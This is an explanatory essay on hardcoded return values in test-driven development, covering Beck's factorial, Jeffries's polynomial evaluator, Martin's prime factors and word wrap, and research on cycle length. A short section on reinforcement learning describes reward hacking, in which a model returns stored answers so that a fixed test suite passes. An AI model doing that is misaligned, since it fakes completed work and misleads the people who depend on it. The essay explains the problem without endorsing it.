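# Hardcoded return values as a permitted step in test-driven development, and why reinforcement learning leaves them in place

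## What test-driven development is and why it permits a constant

Test-driven development (TDD) is a way of writing software in which the programmer writes a small automated test, then writes code that passes it, then tidies the code, and repeats these steps until no planned tests remain. Kent Beck, an American programmer, developed it in the mid-1990s and published the standard book on it, *Test-Driven Development*, in 2002. He calls it a rediscovery because, at twelve, he had read a book that told programmers to type in the output they expected and then write code until the real output matched. Beck (2002) thanks that book's unknown author.

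In test-driven development (TDD), a programmer may pass a first test by writing code that ignores its input and returns the answer the test checks for. The programmer knows this code is wrong for almost every other input, but TDD permits it because general code should replace the constant within a few minutes. When an AI model is trained to program with rewards from a fixed set of tests, the constant can stay permanently.

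### Unit tests and the TDD cycle

A unit test is a short piece of code that runs one small part of a program and compares the result with an answer the programmer already knows. In the language Python, a test for an addition function might look like this:

```
def test_add():
    assert add(3, 5) == 8
```

The second line is an assertion, and the test fails if the comparison is false. Programmers run many such tests together with a tool, often one from the "xUnit" family (JUnit, for Java, is the best known). The tool shows a green bar when every test passes and a red bar when any fails.

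Beck reduces the method to two rules: write new code only if an automated test has failed, and eliminate duplication. The rules produce a cycle of three phases, "red, green, refactor". In the red phase, the programmer writes a new test that fails, perhaps because the function doesn't exist yet. In the green phase, the programmer makes the quickest change that passes the test, "committing whatever sins necessary in the process". In the refactor phase, the programmer cleans up those shortcuts, improving the code's structure without changing its behaviour.

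Two decades later Beck was still meeting critics who attacked procedures he had never proposed, such as writing all the tests before any code. In December 2023 he set out the steps again in *Canon TDD*:

1. List the situations that the new behaviour has to cover: the basic case, a service that times out, a key missing from the database.
2. Turn exactly one item on the list into a test that runs.
3. Change the code until this test and all the earlier ones pass. If new cases come to mind, add them to the list.
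4. Refactor, if the design would benefit.
5. Return to step 2 until the list is empty.

Beck lists mistakes that people make at these steps. Some people turn the whole list into tests at the start, then have to redo many of them when they change their minds after getting the first one to pass. Others write tests without assertions, which run the code but check nothing. At step 3, he warns against deleting assertions so that a test only appears to pass ("Make it pass for real"). He also warns against copying the value the code computed into the test as the expected answer, because the value of a test comes largely from working out the answer twice. Other mistakes are refactoring in the middle of step 3 and abstracting too soon.

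Returning a constant is not in the catalogue, probably because it leaves the test intact, whereas deleting an assertion removes evidence that the code is wrong. The list still holds other cases, and `return 8` will fail most of them. Step 3 also requires the earlier tests to keep passing, so the programmer cannot simply swap one constant for another. A green bar completes the current step, but the work continues until the list is empty.

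### Three ways to reach green

Beck's book gives three ways to make a failing test pass. One of them, "obvious implementation", means typing the general code at once because the programmer already knows it. For the addition test, that code is `return a + b`.

"Fake it" starts from a constant and turns it into an expression. Beck's example, in the chapter *Green Bar Patterns*, comes from a project in which he builds an xUnit tool of his own. The tool has to print a summary of how many tests ran and how many failed, and his first version of the summary is fixed text:

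```
return "1 run, 0 failed"
```

He then replaces part of the text with a variable:

```
return "%d run, 0 failed" % self.runCount
```

Here `%d` marks a slot for a number, and `self.runCount` holds the count of tests run. The code now calculates the 1, but the 0 is still a constant. In the chapter *Dealing with Failure*, Beck adds a test that code with a fixed 0 cannot pass, because the test records one failure and checks for the summary "1 run, 1 failed".

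"Triangulate" means generalising only when a second or later example shows that the specific version is wrong. Beck borrows the word from radio, where it takes two stations a known distance apart to locate a transmitter. He demonstrates it with a method that checks whether two sums of money are equal. His first test asserts that $5 equals $5, and his first code returns `true` whatever the input. He then adds an assertion that $5 does not equal $6. The constant fails this assertion, so he writes code that compares the two amounts.

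Popular accounts tend to confuse "fake it" with "triangulate" because both begin with a constant. In *TDD Heuristics* (2021), the software consultancy QWAN tells readers that if they can get away with faking, they need another test case. That describes triangulation, though the post also lists a second remedy, removing the duplication between test and code.

In "fake it", the programmer replaces the constant with general code by removing duplication, without adding a test. In one chapter of Beck's book, a function returns a fixed $10 to satisfy a test that adds $5 and $5. The ten in the code repeats information already in the test's two fives, and Beck does not mark the test as done until he has removed the repetition. *Driving the implementation from Specification*, a chapter published on Leanpub, shows the steps for the addition example. The programmer starts with `return 8`, then rewrites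 it as `return 3 + 5`, which expresses the same value through the test's inputs. The 3 is the first input, so the line becomes `return a + 5`, and then `return a + b`, with the same single test passing at every step.

The same chapter then triangulates addition, which takes many more steps. The first example is 0 + 0 = 0, and the code returns 0. The second is 1 + 0 = 1, which the programmer handles with a special case: if the first input is 1, return 1. A third example, 2 + 0 = 2, gets a special case too. After the third case, the programmer notices that every branch returns the first input and replaces them all with `return a`. Two further examples, 2 + 1 and 2 + 2, lead the programmer to generalize the second input in the same way. The chapter describes this process as absurdly elaborate for a plus sign and includes it only to show the steps.

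Unlike the shorter example, this one shows that a second test case can rule out a single constant without producing a general rule. At every stage, a longer table of stored answers would also have passed. The programmer kept extending such a table as new tests failed, until he or she saw the pattern and wrote the general rule.

Tests can also rule out the constant from the start. The Leanpub chapter describes a version of the addition test that picks its two inputs arbitrarily and compares the result with their sum. The programmer can't hardcode the answer without knowing the inputs in advance. However, the test now contains the formula it is supposed to check, which is harmless for addition but less so for anything difficult.

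Replacing a constant with general code changes what the function does, so it is not refactoring in the strict sense. *TDD: Tension, Release, and Generalization*, on the site XP123, gives the example of a function that should return the length of a text. The test uses "abc", the first code is `return 3`, and the next version returns the actual length. Both versions pass the test, but they behave differently for every text that isn't three characters long. The article treats this step as a separate activity, generalisation, and describes it as a guess about the tests the programmer would write next. The guess can be wrong, so it is sensible to add a few tests that the programmer expects to pass. Beck has since made generalisation a separate step too, in *The Generalize Step In TDD* (2025).

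Beck is less dogmatic about when to use each technique than many demonstrations of TDD. In the chapter on equality, he writes that he triangulates "only when I am completely unsure of how to refactor". If he can already see the general solution, he sees no need for another test to give him permission to write it. A reader's summary, *Notes on "Test-Driven Development by Example" by Kent Beck* (2016), collects other passages with page numbers. When things are going smoothly, Beck writes one obvious implementation after another. When a test fails unexpectedly, he goes back to faking implementations until his confidence returns. He would not usually fake something as simple as `plus()`, and he sees no particular virtue in the smaller steps being only partial solutions.

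The choice therefore depends on how sure the programmer is. Simple teaching examples mostly use triangulation, which, according to the Leanpub chapter, leads many novices to think it is the whole of TDD.

### Reasons for returning a constant

If Beck would type `a + b` straight away, the constant needs some justification. One reason to use it is that it checks the test. A new test ought to fail before the code exists, but it might be failing for a bad reason, such as a faulty set-up or a comparison that can never succeed. Returning the expected value shows that the test can pass. *Effective Tests* (Los Techies, 2011) calls this a counterpart to "failing for the right reason". However, if the programmer has worked out the expected value wrongly, the constant will repeat the mistake and the test will still pass.

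Another reason is speed. TDD depends on small steps, and James Shore, in *AoAD2 Practice*, wants feedback within a minute or two of each one because, he argues, TDD reveals mistakes but does not prevent them. Returning a constant makes the test pass in seconds. XP123 points out that it is also safest to work from a state where all tests pass. A programmer can then merge a colleague's changes or reorganise the code, and if a test fails, the cause is whatever just changed. Beck compares tests to the teeth of a ratchet on a well crank, with harder problems requiring smaller steps just as a heavier bucket requires teeth that are closer together.

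Returning a constant also keeps the programmer from adding logic that no test requires yet. QWAN gives the example of a function that turns survey results into a plain-text table. When the only test covers a survey with one question, the function can return the literal text of that table, and the programmer doesn't yet have to commit to a design for surveys with many questions. QWAN's consultants use only plain values as fakes, because they have found that fakes built from conditions and flags leave them stuck.

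Los Techies also justifies the constant as a way to find weak tests. If a hardcoded value passes, the tests are weak at that point, and someone could later break the real code without causing a test to fail. The programmer can see from this which case to add to the test list. This only works if the person who notices the gap can also add a test.

### The objection that it is busywork

Deliberately writing wrong code and then adding tests to expose it can look like a waste of a competent programmer's time. Worse, it can lead to bad code. In *TDD in education, they're doing it wrong* (2010), Eric Smith reported that his professor had made this complaint, telling a class that writing the simplest code for each test ends in a tangle of conditions.

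Erik Dietrich shows how that happens in *TDD: Simplest is not Stupidest*, on his blog DaedTech. His example is a function that checks whether a number is even. The first test uses 1, and `return false` passes. The next uses 2, so the code becomes `return target == 2`, which also passes a test for 3. For 4, the programmer adds `|| target == 4` (`||` means "or"). After 6 and 8, the programmer may get tired of this and write a loop that compares the input with every even number the machine can represent. Each step follows the cycle, but the resulting function is ridiculous.

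Dietrich replies that this programmer has confused the simplest code with the stupidest. Testing whether the remainder after division by two is zero takes one condition, while comparing the input with 2 and then with 4 takes two, plus another for each new example. The remainder test is therefore simpler, even though it is more sophisticated. He suggests that after each cycle the programmer should be able to name a way in which the code is closer to finished. Going from one fixed answer to code that separates 1 from 2 counts as progress, but going from two correct values to three does not, and at that point the programmer should use the refactoring phase to cover the whole set. Robert C. Martin, another early advocate of TDD, has a similar maxim that code should get more generic as tests get more specific.

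A commenter asked Dietrich whether an experienced developer would really write three or four deliberately inadequate versions to keep up the rhythm. Dietrich answered that he would probably write `return false` to get the function defined, then jump to the remainder, and would add the `== 2` version only if he was struggling. This agrees with Beck, who in *Why TDD Doesn't Lead to Dumb Code* rejects as a strawman the related charge that test-driven programmers never generalise.

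The reply succeeds, but it depends on the programmer's judgement. Both `target == 2 || target == 4` and the remainder calculation pass the tests. Dietrich's programmer prefers the calculation because he knows what "even" means and expects other inputs.

### Evidence on step size and test order

Much of the case for the constant is a case for small steps, and there is some data on whether small steps help. *A Dissection of the Test-Driven Development Process* (Fucci, Erdogmus and colleagues, 2016) studied 39 professional developers at two companies, a Finnish security firm and an Estonian maker of online entertainment platforms. The developers attended five-day workshops on unit testing and TDD, where they worked test-first in some sessions and wrote the tests after the code in others, still in short cycles. They worked on up to three tasks: steering a vehicle on a grid, scoring a bowling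 game, and extending a concert recommendation system. Discarding incomplete records left 82 data points, each covering one developer on one task.

A plug-in in the programming environment logged what the developers did and split it into cycles, each ending in a successful test run. From the log the researchers computed four measures:

| Measure | How the researchers computed it |
|---|---|
| Granularity | Median length of a cycle, in minutes |
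| Uniformity | How far cycle lengths typically strayed from that median |
| Sequencing | Percentage of cycles in which the test came before the code |
| Refactoring effort | Percentage of cycles that the tool classed as refactoring |

Fucci and colleagues scored quality with their own acceptance tests. The score was the average percentage of assertions that passed across the features a developer had attempted, and a feature counted as attempted if at least one of its assertions passed. They note that a hardcoded implementation could be enough for a feature to count as attempted. Such code earned only partial credit when the remaining assertions failed.

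The median cycle lasted a little over four minutes, and about a third of cycles were test-first. The researchers fitted a regression, a statistical model, relating quality to all four measures together, then dropped the measures that added too little, including sequencing. Each extra minute of typical cycle length was associated with a loss of 0.34 points of quality out of 100 (p = .04). Less regular cycles were also associated with lower quality, but that result could more easily be due to chance (p = .09). A typical cycle of eight minutes, compared with the longest in the data at around 50, was associated with quality about 14 points higher. Cycles shorter than the usually recommended five to ten minutes brought little further improvement.

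The final model explained only 12% of the variation in quality. The researchers did not assign cycle lengths, so skill may well account for part of the link. An earlier study by Müller and Höfer, which Fucci and colleagues discuss, found that the length and regularity of cycles best separated experts from novices. More refactoring was associated with lower quality, even though test-driven development relies on refactoring to clean up code. The researchers suspect that their tool counted many cycles as refactoring when developers were also adding new, untested code.

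The finding on test order has better support because two controlled experiments by Pančur and colleagues, which kept step size comparable, also found no effect. However, the study's tasks had fixed requirements that the developers knew from the start, so it could not detect whether writing tests first helps developers work out what the software should do.

The study provides only indirect evidence about the constant, because it did not measure how often developers hardcoded a return value or how long that value stayed in the code. The results favour short, steady cycles over long ones, but give little reason to think that the very smallest steps are better than small ones.

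### Terms from reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning trains an AI model by trial and reward. The model attempts a task, a scoring procedure gives the attempt a number (the reward), and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. One attempt, from receiving the task to receiving the reward, is an episode. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, an automatic check computes the reward, for example by comparing a mathematical answer with the known one or by running a program against its tests. Reward hacking means getting a high reward without doing what the task's designers intended. In programming tasks, a model can do this with a hardcoded solution, which is code that returns stored answers for the tested inputs instead of computing them. If the reward depends only on a fixed test suite and the stored answers cover every test, that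 code gets the same reward as a correct program.

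## Beck's factorial and Jeffries's polynomial: the programmer generalises the constant

In *Why TDD Doesn't Lead to Dumb Code* (April 2025), Kent Beck replies to the charge that test-driven programmers never generalise. He gives a short worked example in which he replaces a constant with general code, although no failing test requires him to. Beck thinks test-driven code, like any other code, is exactly as good as the design decisions that go into it.

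### Beck's factorial

The factorial of a whole number is the product of all the whole numbers from 1 up to it, so the factorial of 4 is 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, or 24. Beck's first test asserts that `factorial(1)` equals 1, and he passes it by returning 1. He then adds an assertion that `factorial(2)` equals 2. To get back to green quickly he adds a branch, which looks like this in Python:

```
def factorial(n):
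    if n == 1: return 1
    return 2
```

A programmer could carry on in this way, with another line for 3 and another for 4. Beck stops at two and rewrites the last line instead, in three steps:

```
return 2 * 1
return n * 1
return n * factorial(n - 1)
```

First he notices that the 2 is the product 2 × 1. The 2 in that product is the function's input, so he replaces it with `n`. The 1 is the factorial of the next number down, so he replaces it with a call to the function itself. To compute the factorial of 4, the finished function multiplies 4 by the factorial of 3, which it gets by multiplying 3 by the factorial of 2, and so on down to the branch for 1.

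Both tests pass after every step, and Beck adds no third test, so these steps are "fake it" and not "triangulate". He calls the versions before and after a step "observationally equivalent", but this is true only for the inputs he tests. Working out the values for a few more inputs shows where the versions part:

| Last line of the function | n = 1 | n = 2 | n = 3 | n = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `return 2` | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
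| `return 2 * 1` | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| `return n * 1` | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| `return n * factorial(n - 1)` | 1 | 2 | 6 | 24 |

### Wrong programs that pass the same tests

The code in the third row of the table returns its input unchanged, but in a roundabout way. A programmer could replace the branch and the multiplication with `return n`, and both of Beck's tests would still pass.

This counts against the idea that a preference for simple code will remove special cases. That preference worked for Erik Dietrich's even-number function, where the remainder calculation was both the simplest code and correct. Here `return n` is simpler than the factorial, since it has no condition or arithmetic, but it is wrong from 3 onwards. Beck took the last step because he knows what a factorial is. A programmer who had the two assertions but didn't recognise the word "factorial" would have had good reason to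 stop at `return n`.

A third assertion, that `factorial(3)` equals 6, rules out `return n`, which gives 3. Someone could still see that 6 is 3 × 2, keep the branch for 1, and write `return n * (n - 1)`, which passes all three tests but gives 12 for `factorial(4)`. Asserting that `factorial(4)` equals 24 rules out this formula too, though other wrong formulas will pass however many assertions are added.

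A finite set of examples can determine a function only if the programmer already knows what kind of function it is. McBride, in *A polynomial testing principle*, proves this for polynomials, which are sums of multiples of powers of a variable, such as 3x² + 5x + 7. The degree of a polynomial is its highest power. If two polynomials have degree at most n and agree on n + 1 different inputs, they agree on every input. Three tests are therefore enough for a polynomial of degree two, provided the code is known to compute a polynomial of degree two or less. The factorial isn't a polynomial, and for any finite list of factorials, there is a polynomial that matches the whole list but gives wrong values afterwards.

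Beck calls his final version "perfectly general", which is right for whole numbers from 1 upwards. The factorial of 0 is 1 by convention, but his function never returns an answer for 0, because it calls itself with -1, then -2, and so on, without reaching the branch for 1. The only version in the derivation that handles 0 correctly is the original `return 1`. An RIT exercise, *Introduction to Unit Testing with Ruby*, has students write a factorial that gives 120 for 5 and only then add a test for 0.

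Beck doesn't discuss 0, but he concedes that he sometimes has too few tests to rule out bad code, and that a naive assumption can stay in the code for a while before he meets a case where it fails. He also admits that he may not know how to generalise, and can have two, three, four or thirteen special cases, "sometimes for years", before he sees the pattern. He thinks this is fine as long as the code works for the cases people care about.

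These concessions matter more than the article's tone suggests, because Beck also enjoys generalising early. He compares it to "golfing", competing to write a program in the fewest symbols, and suggests contests to find the fewest tests and the earliest generalisation that give the right behaviour. With fewer tests, the programmer has to supply more from his own knowledge. C2 Wiki's *Fake It*, a page on an early website where programmers discussed such patterns, recommends the constant for nearly the opposite purpose, to force the programmer to write comprehensive tests. Beck gets the right factorial function from two tests, which are far from comprehensive.

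### Jeffries's polynomial evaluator

The same thing happens in a longer example, where the general rule is harder to see. Ron Jeffries was one of the founders of Extreme Programming, the style of software development that made TDD popular. Jeffries (2022) was puzzled that programmers test code at only a few points and still expect it to be general. He recalls that in the early days of TDD, people asked why a programmer couldn't just check for the tests' inputs and return the right answers.

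To explore this, Jeffries builds an object called `Poly`, which takes the coefficients of a polynomial (the numbers that multiply each power of x) and computes the polynomial's value for any x. The coefficients 3, 5 and 7, for example, stand for 3x² + 5x + 7. His written description of the task requires `Poly` to work for polynomials of any degree. He pretends not to know much about polynomials so that the exercise resembles problems the programmer really doesn't know how to solve.

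He writes four tests, one at a time, and does just enough to pass each:

| Polynomial tested | Expected values | How the code passes |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 at x = 1 | Returns 5 |
| 7 | 7 at x = 3 | Stores the coefficient and returns it |
| 2x + 5 | 5 at x = 0, 7 at x = 1 | Uses separate branches for one and two coefficients |
| 3x² + 5x + 7 | 7 at x = 0, 29 at x = 2 | Adds a branch for three coefficients |

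The first constant lasts for one test. By the fourth test, the code no longer stores any answers, but it has a separate formula for each number of coefficients. Jeffries works in the language Lua. In Python the method would look roughly like this:

```
def at(self, x):
    if self.c is not None:
        return self.a*x*x + self.b*x + self.c
    elif self.b is not None:
        return self.a*x + self.b
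    else:
        return self.a
```

All four tests pass, and Jeffries, still pretending to be dim, is ready to add branches for as long as necessary. He asks his imaginary customer, the "polynomial person", how many coefficients there will be, and the customer answers, "Lots, maybe over 100." Jeffries doesn't want to type that many branches. He briefly considers having the program generate them, but that seems wrong to him.

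He then redesigns the method without touching the tests. He puts the coefficients in a list, so that the code can refer to them by position, and reverses the order of the branches so that the shortest polynomial comes first. At this stage each branch still calculates its answer from scratch. After some rearranging, he notices that each one could take the previous result, multiply it by x and add the next coefficient. To make the first step look like the others he starts from a result of 0, which adds duplication on purpose. Now he has three identical steps in a row, and he can replace them with a loop:

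```
def at(self, x):
    result = 0
    for coefficient in self.args:
        result = result*x + coefficient
    return result
```

For 3x² + 5x + 7 at x = 2, the loop starts from 0 and reaches 3, then 3 × 2 + 5 = 11, then 11 × 2 + 7 = 29. This is Horner's method. The finished code is shorter than the version with three branches, and it accepts any number of coefficients.

The tests showed Jeffries when he had broken something. When he first added the third coefficient, he forgot to store it, and the tests failed until he did. Later, while turning the repeated steps into a loop, he twice left lines inside it that belonged outside. Both times the tests failed, and he went back to the last working version and tried again. But the tests gave him no reason to start the redesign, because they were all passing when he began.

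### What the polynomial tests miss

The version with three branches ignores a fourth coefficient. Lua discards extra arguments without an error, so a user who enters 1, 0, 0 and 0, meaning x³, gets the answer for x². At x = 2, the result is 4 instead of 8. The four tests can't detect this because none has more than three coefficients.

The fault also remains through most of the redesign. Jeffries's first loop runs three times, so it drops a fourth coefficient just as the branches did. The fault disappears only when he changes the loop to cover the whole list, and the tests pass before and after that change. He considers writing one more test "just to be sure", but decides he wouldn't bother unless it made him or his colleagues happier.

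The test for 3x² + 5x + 7 has a smaller gap. It checks the answer only at x = 0 and x = 2, the only two numbers for which doubling and squaring give the same result. If Jeffries had typed `2*x` instead of `x*x` in the branch for three coefficients, every test would have passed, but the answer at x = 1 would have been 18 instead of 15. McBride's principle requires three inputs at degree two, and a third input would have exposed this mistake.

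J. B. Rainsberger, who also teaches TDD, repeated the exercise with more thorough tests in The Code Whisperer's *Polynomial Kata* (a kata is a small practice problem for programmers). For constant polynomials, he uses a property-based test, in which a tool generates many inputs and checks that a general statement holds for all of them. For polynomials of higher degree, he returns to individual examples. Those of degree two use x = 3 and x = 4, which would catch the confusion between doubling and squaring.

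Rainsberger's method is close to Beck's. He adds a branch for the new situation, hardcodes its answer, replaces the literal number with a calculation if he can see one, and then tries to merge the branches. He admits that this may look like overkill for a simple problem, but he has come to trust it when he can't yet see the pattern.

He, too, stopped testing at degree two. By degree three he felt "entirely confident" that his code was right, so he wrote no more tests, though he would have written as many as a colleague needed to feel the same. His post opens with a worked example of degree three, 5x³ + 4x² + 19x + 3, which equals 823 at x = 5, so he already had the input and expected answer for another test. His confidence was justified, since his final code handles that case, but it came from understanding the code rather than from a test result.

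### Why the special cases stop

Beck and Jeffries both answer the objection that TDD produces a list of special cases partly by describing how programmers behave. Beck says that "almost nobody" keeps adding a line for each test, and that he never copies and pastes endlessly, because he gets bored. Jeffries recalls answering that programmers are "not quite dull enough" to trick themselves in this way.

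These are experienced programmers' reports about themselves and their colleagues, without figures. "Almost nobody" allows for a few people who do it, and Beck hints that he could tell stories about them. Still, the claim is plausible for anyone who has to type the branches by hand and then maintain the code.

Beck's other reason, which doesn't depend on temperament, is that the hardcoded factorial is coupled to its tests, meaning that a change to one forces a change to the other. Each assertion about a new number requires another line in the function. Once the function is general, a programmer can add assertions for 3, 4 and 10 without editing it. The programmer can also change how the function works without editing the tests, for example by replacing the recursion with a loop, which Beck leaves as an exercise.

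Jeffries used that second freedom when he rebuilt the whole method under the same four tests. The freedom is only as safe as the tests are thorough, however. A programmer who accidentally wrote a loop that returned `n` would still pass Beck's two assertions.

On DaedTech, Dietrich makes a similar argument about users. He writes that nobody would put code into production if it needed changing for every new input, then corrects himself because some people do. In both arguments, hardcoding makes work for whoever has to deal with the next case. If nobody will ever add an assertion or enter a new number, the function is just as tightly coupled to its tests, but the coupling makes no extra work.

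Jeffries goes further than Beck and argues that TDD leads programmers away from special cases. In his view, programmers keep adding branches when they no longer understand a program and are afraid to change its design, so they patch in each new feature and hope the old ones still work. Tests reduce that fear. This is a good argument that TDD makes special cases easier to remove, and his own mistakes with the loop support it, but it doesn't show that a programmer will choose to remove them.

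### How far the answer depends on intent

In these examples, the programmer generalises because he wants code that works for inputs he hasn't tested. Beck knows the definition of a factorial. Jeffries has a written description that covers polynomials of any degree, and the customer confirms this when Jeffries asks. If the customer had answered "three, and never more", the version with branches would have been finished, though a little clumsy, and would have passed the same four tests.

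A list of special cases is sometimes acceptable. The largest factorial that fits in a 64-bit integer is that of 20, so a table of 21 stored answers, for 0 to 20, would be a complete and fast factorial function for a program that uses those integers. Whether a table is a bad shortcut or a sensible design depends on which inputs the function has to handle, and a programmer often learns that from something other than the tests.

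Even a programmer with the right intentions may not act on them. In *Design in TDD*, a companion post from the same month, Beck replies to John Ousterhout, a Stanford computer scientist who thinks TDD works against good design because it encourages tiny increments. Beck answers that TDD gives him regular reminders to think about design. After a test passes, for instance, he asks himself what design would have made the change easier, and sometimes he moves the code towards it.

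Beck asks that question out of habit, and he is free to skip it. He accepts that a programmer working in small steps can arrive at a poor design with no easy path to a better one, or can fail to see the better one because the existing code is so complicated. Once a system runs, strong demand for the next feature may also lead the programmer to neglect the design. Any of these problems could leave Jeffries's three branches in place for years while every test passed.

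Programmers also disagree about how long to wait before generalising. Destroy All Software's screencast *When to Generalize in TDD* calls hardcoding an answer "sliming" and leaves open whether to write the full code next or first add another test that forces it. The presenter shows cases where he goes straight to the full code. A programmer who does this reaches the full code sooner, but the hardcoded version would also pass his tests.

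## Martin's prime factors and word wrap: an order of preference for code changes

Beck and Jeffries stopped adding special cases because they got bored and knew what their code was for. Robert C. Martin tried to give programmers a rule instead: "As the tests get more specific, the code gets more generic." In *The Transformation Priority Premise* (2013), Martin says he coined it because his TDD students were writing code that mirrored the tests.

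His example is a function that lists the prime factors of a number, which are the primes that multiply together to give it (2, 2 and 3 for 12). A student who mirrors the tests writes one branch for each expected answer. Martin's examples are in Java, but in Python the code would be:

```
def prime_factors(n):
    if n == 1: return []
    if n == 2: return [2]
    if n == 3: return [3]
    if n == 4: return [2, 2]
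    ...
```

Newcomers often asked Martin why TDD doesn't lead to this. He answered with the maxim, which usually satisfied them, especially after he worked through the example. The maxim still leaves the choice to the programmer. In *As the Tests get more Specific, the Code gets more Generic* (2009), Martin writes that by the second or third test the programmer must decide whether to mirror the tests or look for a general algorithm.

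The same post gives figures from FitNesse, a testing tool that Martin worked on. In a year its tests grew from 15,000 lines to 26,000, while the rest of the code grew only from 30,000 to 32,000. Code that mirrored its tests would have grown about as fast as they did. However, the figures would look the same if the team had mostly added tests for existing features.

### Returning zero in the bowling exercise

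Martin also teaches TDD with a program that scores a game of bowling. The first test rolls twenty balls that knock down no pins and checks that the score is 0. Martin passes it with `return 0`, and the programmers in the class roll their eyes and groan.

Martin used to agree with them that this was brainless, and defended it as a way to postpone decisions and check the test. He later came to think that `return 0` is a specific case in the correct form, because the score should be a whole number and 0 is the right one for this game. In the next test, each of the twenty balls knocks down one pin, so the score should be 20. Martin adds up the pins in a variable called `score` and changes `return 0` to `return score`. The function has the same shape but is more general, because a variable, unlike a constant, can hold many values.

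A constant can easily have the correct form, since `return 7` also returns a whole number. Martin's point is stronger when the early code survives into the finished program. In Martin's (2010) short story *Specifics and Generics*, two programmers build a stack, which returns the most recently added item first. Their method for removing an item first returns a constant (-1, later 0), then a variable, and finally an element of an array. The lines that counted items for the earliest tests end up inside the array's subscripts. One character concludes that early code is "degenerate", meaning that it is young and needs to evolve, but isn't wasted.

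The bowling program doesn't go as smoothly. Its third test includes a spare, in which a player knocks down all ten pins with two balls and earns the next ball's pins as a bonus. Rolls of 5, 5 and 3 should therefore score 16, but a running total gives 13, so Martin removes it and computes the score from an array of all the rolls. He counts this as another step from specific to generic, but it replaces most of the program.

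### The list of transformations

Martin contrasts refactoring with what he calls a transformation: a small edit that changes what the code does, usually to pass a failing test. He lists twelve, roughly from the simplest and least risky to the most complex:

| Rank | Transformation |
|---|---|
| 1 | No code becomes code that returns nil, a value meaning "nothing" |
| 2 | Nil becomes a constant |
| 3 | A constant becomes a more complex constant |
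| 4 | A constant becomes a variable or an argument |
| 5 | One statement becomes several |
| 6 | An `if` splits the code into two paths |
| 7 | A single value becomes an array |
| 8 | An array becomes a more elaborate container |
| 9 | A statement becomes recursion (the function calls itself) |
| 10 | An `if` becomes a `while` loop |
| 11 | An expression becomes a function or algorithm |
| 12 | The code assigns a new value to a variable |

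The "premise" of the title is that programmers should prefer changes near the top of the list and choose tests that they can pass with such changes. If a test seems to need a change from lower down, they should go back and look for an easier test.

Martin's original list of transformations did not rule out the mistake his students had made. Guilherme Silveira, a programmer, applied it to the Fibonacci numbers, in which each number is the sum of the two before it. He wrote seven tests, for positions 0 to 6, and the transformations led him to a list of cases with one stored answer for each position. Martin (2013), in *Fib. The T-P Premise*, calls this obviously wrong and admits that his list did not prevent it. He added a new transformation, "(case)", at the bottom of the list, so that adding another case or `else` to an existing `switch` or `if` became the least preferred change.

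Martin added the entry because he already knew the stored answers were wrong, so the ranking reflects his judgement without explaining it. It also covers only one way of storing answers. The line `return [0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8][n]` passes all seven tests without any cases, and extending it for an eighth test looks like making a constant more complex, which is third from the top of the ranking.

Martin may not have kept the entry either. The table of contents of his *Clean Craftsmanship* (2021) lists only seven transformations, and adding a case is not among them.

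### Prime factors from 1 to 9

Martin invented the prime-factors exercise when he wrote a program to check his son Justin's homework on prime factors. He was astounded by how small some of the code changes were.

For an input of 1, the function returns an empty list. For 2, Martin adds a branch with a stored answer:

```
factors = []
if n > 1:
    factors.append(2)
return factors
```

This code also returns [2] for an input of 3. Martin fixes this by changing one character, so that the line reads `factors.append(n)`, rather than adding a branch for 3. This follows his order of preference, in which turning a constant into an argument is fourth and adding an `if` is sixth.

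The function now treats every number above 1 as prime, so it returns [4] for 4. Martin adds a branch for even numbers:

```
factors = []
if n > 1:
    if n % 2 == 0:
        factors.append(2)
        n //= 2
    if n > 1:
        factors.append(n)
return factors
```

Here `n % 2` is the remainder after dividing by 2, and `n //= 2` halves `n`. For 4, the code records a 2, halves 4 to get 2, and records that as well. Martin's post mistakenly prints `n %= 2`, which replaces `n` with the remainder. For 4 the remainder is 0, so nothing is left to record, and the printed code returns [2] instead of [2, 2] and fails the test it is supposed to pass.

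With the slip corrected, 5, 6 and 7 already work. For 8, the code divides by 2 only once and returns [2, 4]. Martin changes the inner `if` to `while`, so the code keeps halving the number as long as it is even and returns [2, 2, 2].

The last input is 9, for which the code returns [9] because it only looks for factors of 2. Martin writes that the outer `if` becomes a `while`, but that isn't enough, since an input of 3 would then go round the loop forever. The fixed 2 also has to become a variable that increases:

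```
factors = []
divisor = 2
while n > 1:
    while n % divisor == 0:
        factors.append(divisor)
        n //= divisor
    divisor += 1
return factors
```

For 9, the code checks 2, which does not divide it, and then divides by 3 twice. The finished function works for every whole number from 1 upwards and no longer resembles the tests. It relies on two lines that assign new values to variables, the lowest-ranked kind of change on Martin's original list.

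### Word wrap, into the dead end

Martin got the idea of a ranking from the word wrap exercise. The function takes a text and a maximum line length, and inserts line breaks (`\n`) so that no line is too long. It should break at a space if it can, and otherwise in the middle of a word.

On the first attempt, Martin deliberately ignores his own advice. A missing text and an empty text should both give an empty text, and "word" with a limit of 5 should come back unchanged. One `if` and a `return s` cover all of this. Next, "word word" with a limit of 6 should become "word\nword". Martin replaces every space with a line break:

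```
if s is None:
    return ""
return s.replace(" ", "\n")
```

He writes that this feels clever but uses a change from near the bottom of the list. The next test is "word word word" with a limit of 9, which should give "word word\nword". The code breaks the text at both spaces because it doesn't use the limit. No small edit fixes this. Replacing only the last space would pass the test but fail for four words. The programmer has to write a large part of the real algorithm at once, and the test keeps failing until that is done.

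The code that leads into this dead end contains no stored line of text. It is a general rule, but the wrong one.

### Word wrap, past the dead end

Martin goes back to the point where "word" comes through unchanged, having also added a check that rejects limits below 1. He tries "word word" again, can't find a simple way to pass it, and sets it aside. In its place he tests a single word that is too long. "longword" with a limit of 4 should become "long\nword", and he passes the test like this:

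```
if len(s) <= length:
    return s
else:
    return "long\nword"
```

Martin concedes that this looks like cheating but says it isn't. He argues that the `else` opens a new path, which can be thought of as starting out empty. The path then goes through the same first steps as any new function, from no code to nil and from nil to a constant. He could have written those steps and watched them fail, but he didn't see the point.

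This describes the edit accurately, but a programmer who meant to stop there would make exactly the same edit. The difference is that Martin goes straight on to say that the constant has to go. He adds a second assertion to the test: "longerword" with a limit of 6 should become "longer\nword". The fixed text fails, and he replaces it with a calculation:

```
return s[:length] + "\n" + s[length:]
```

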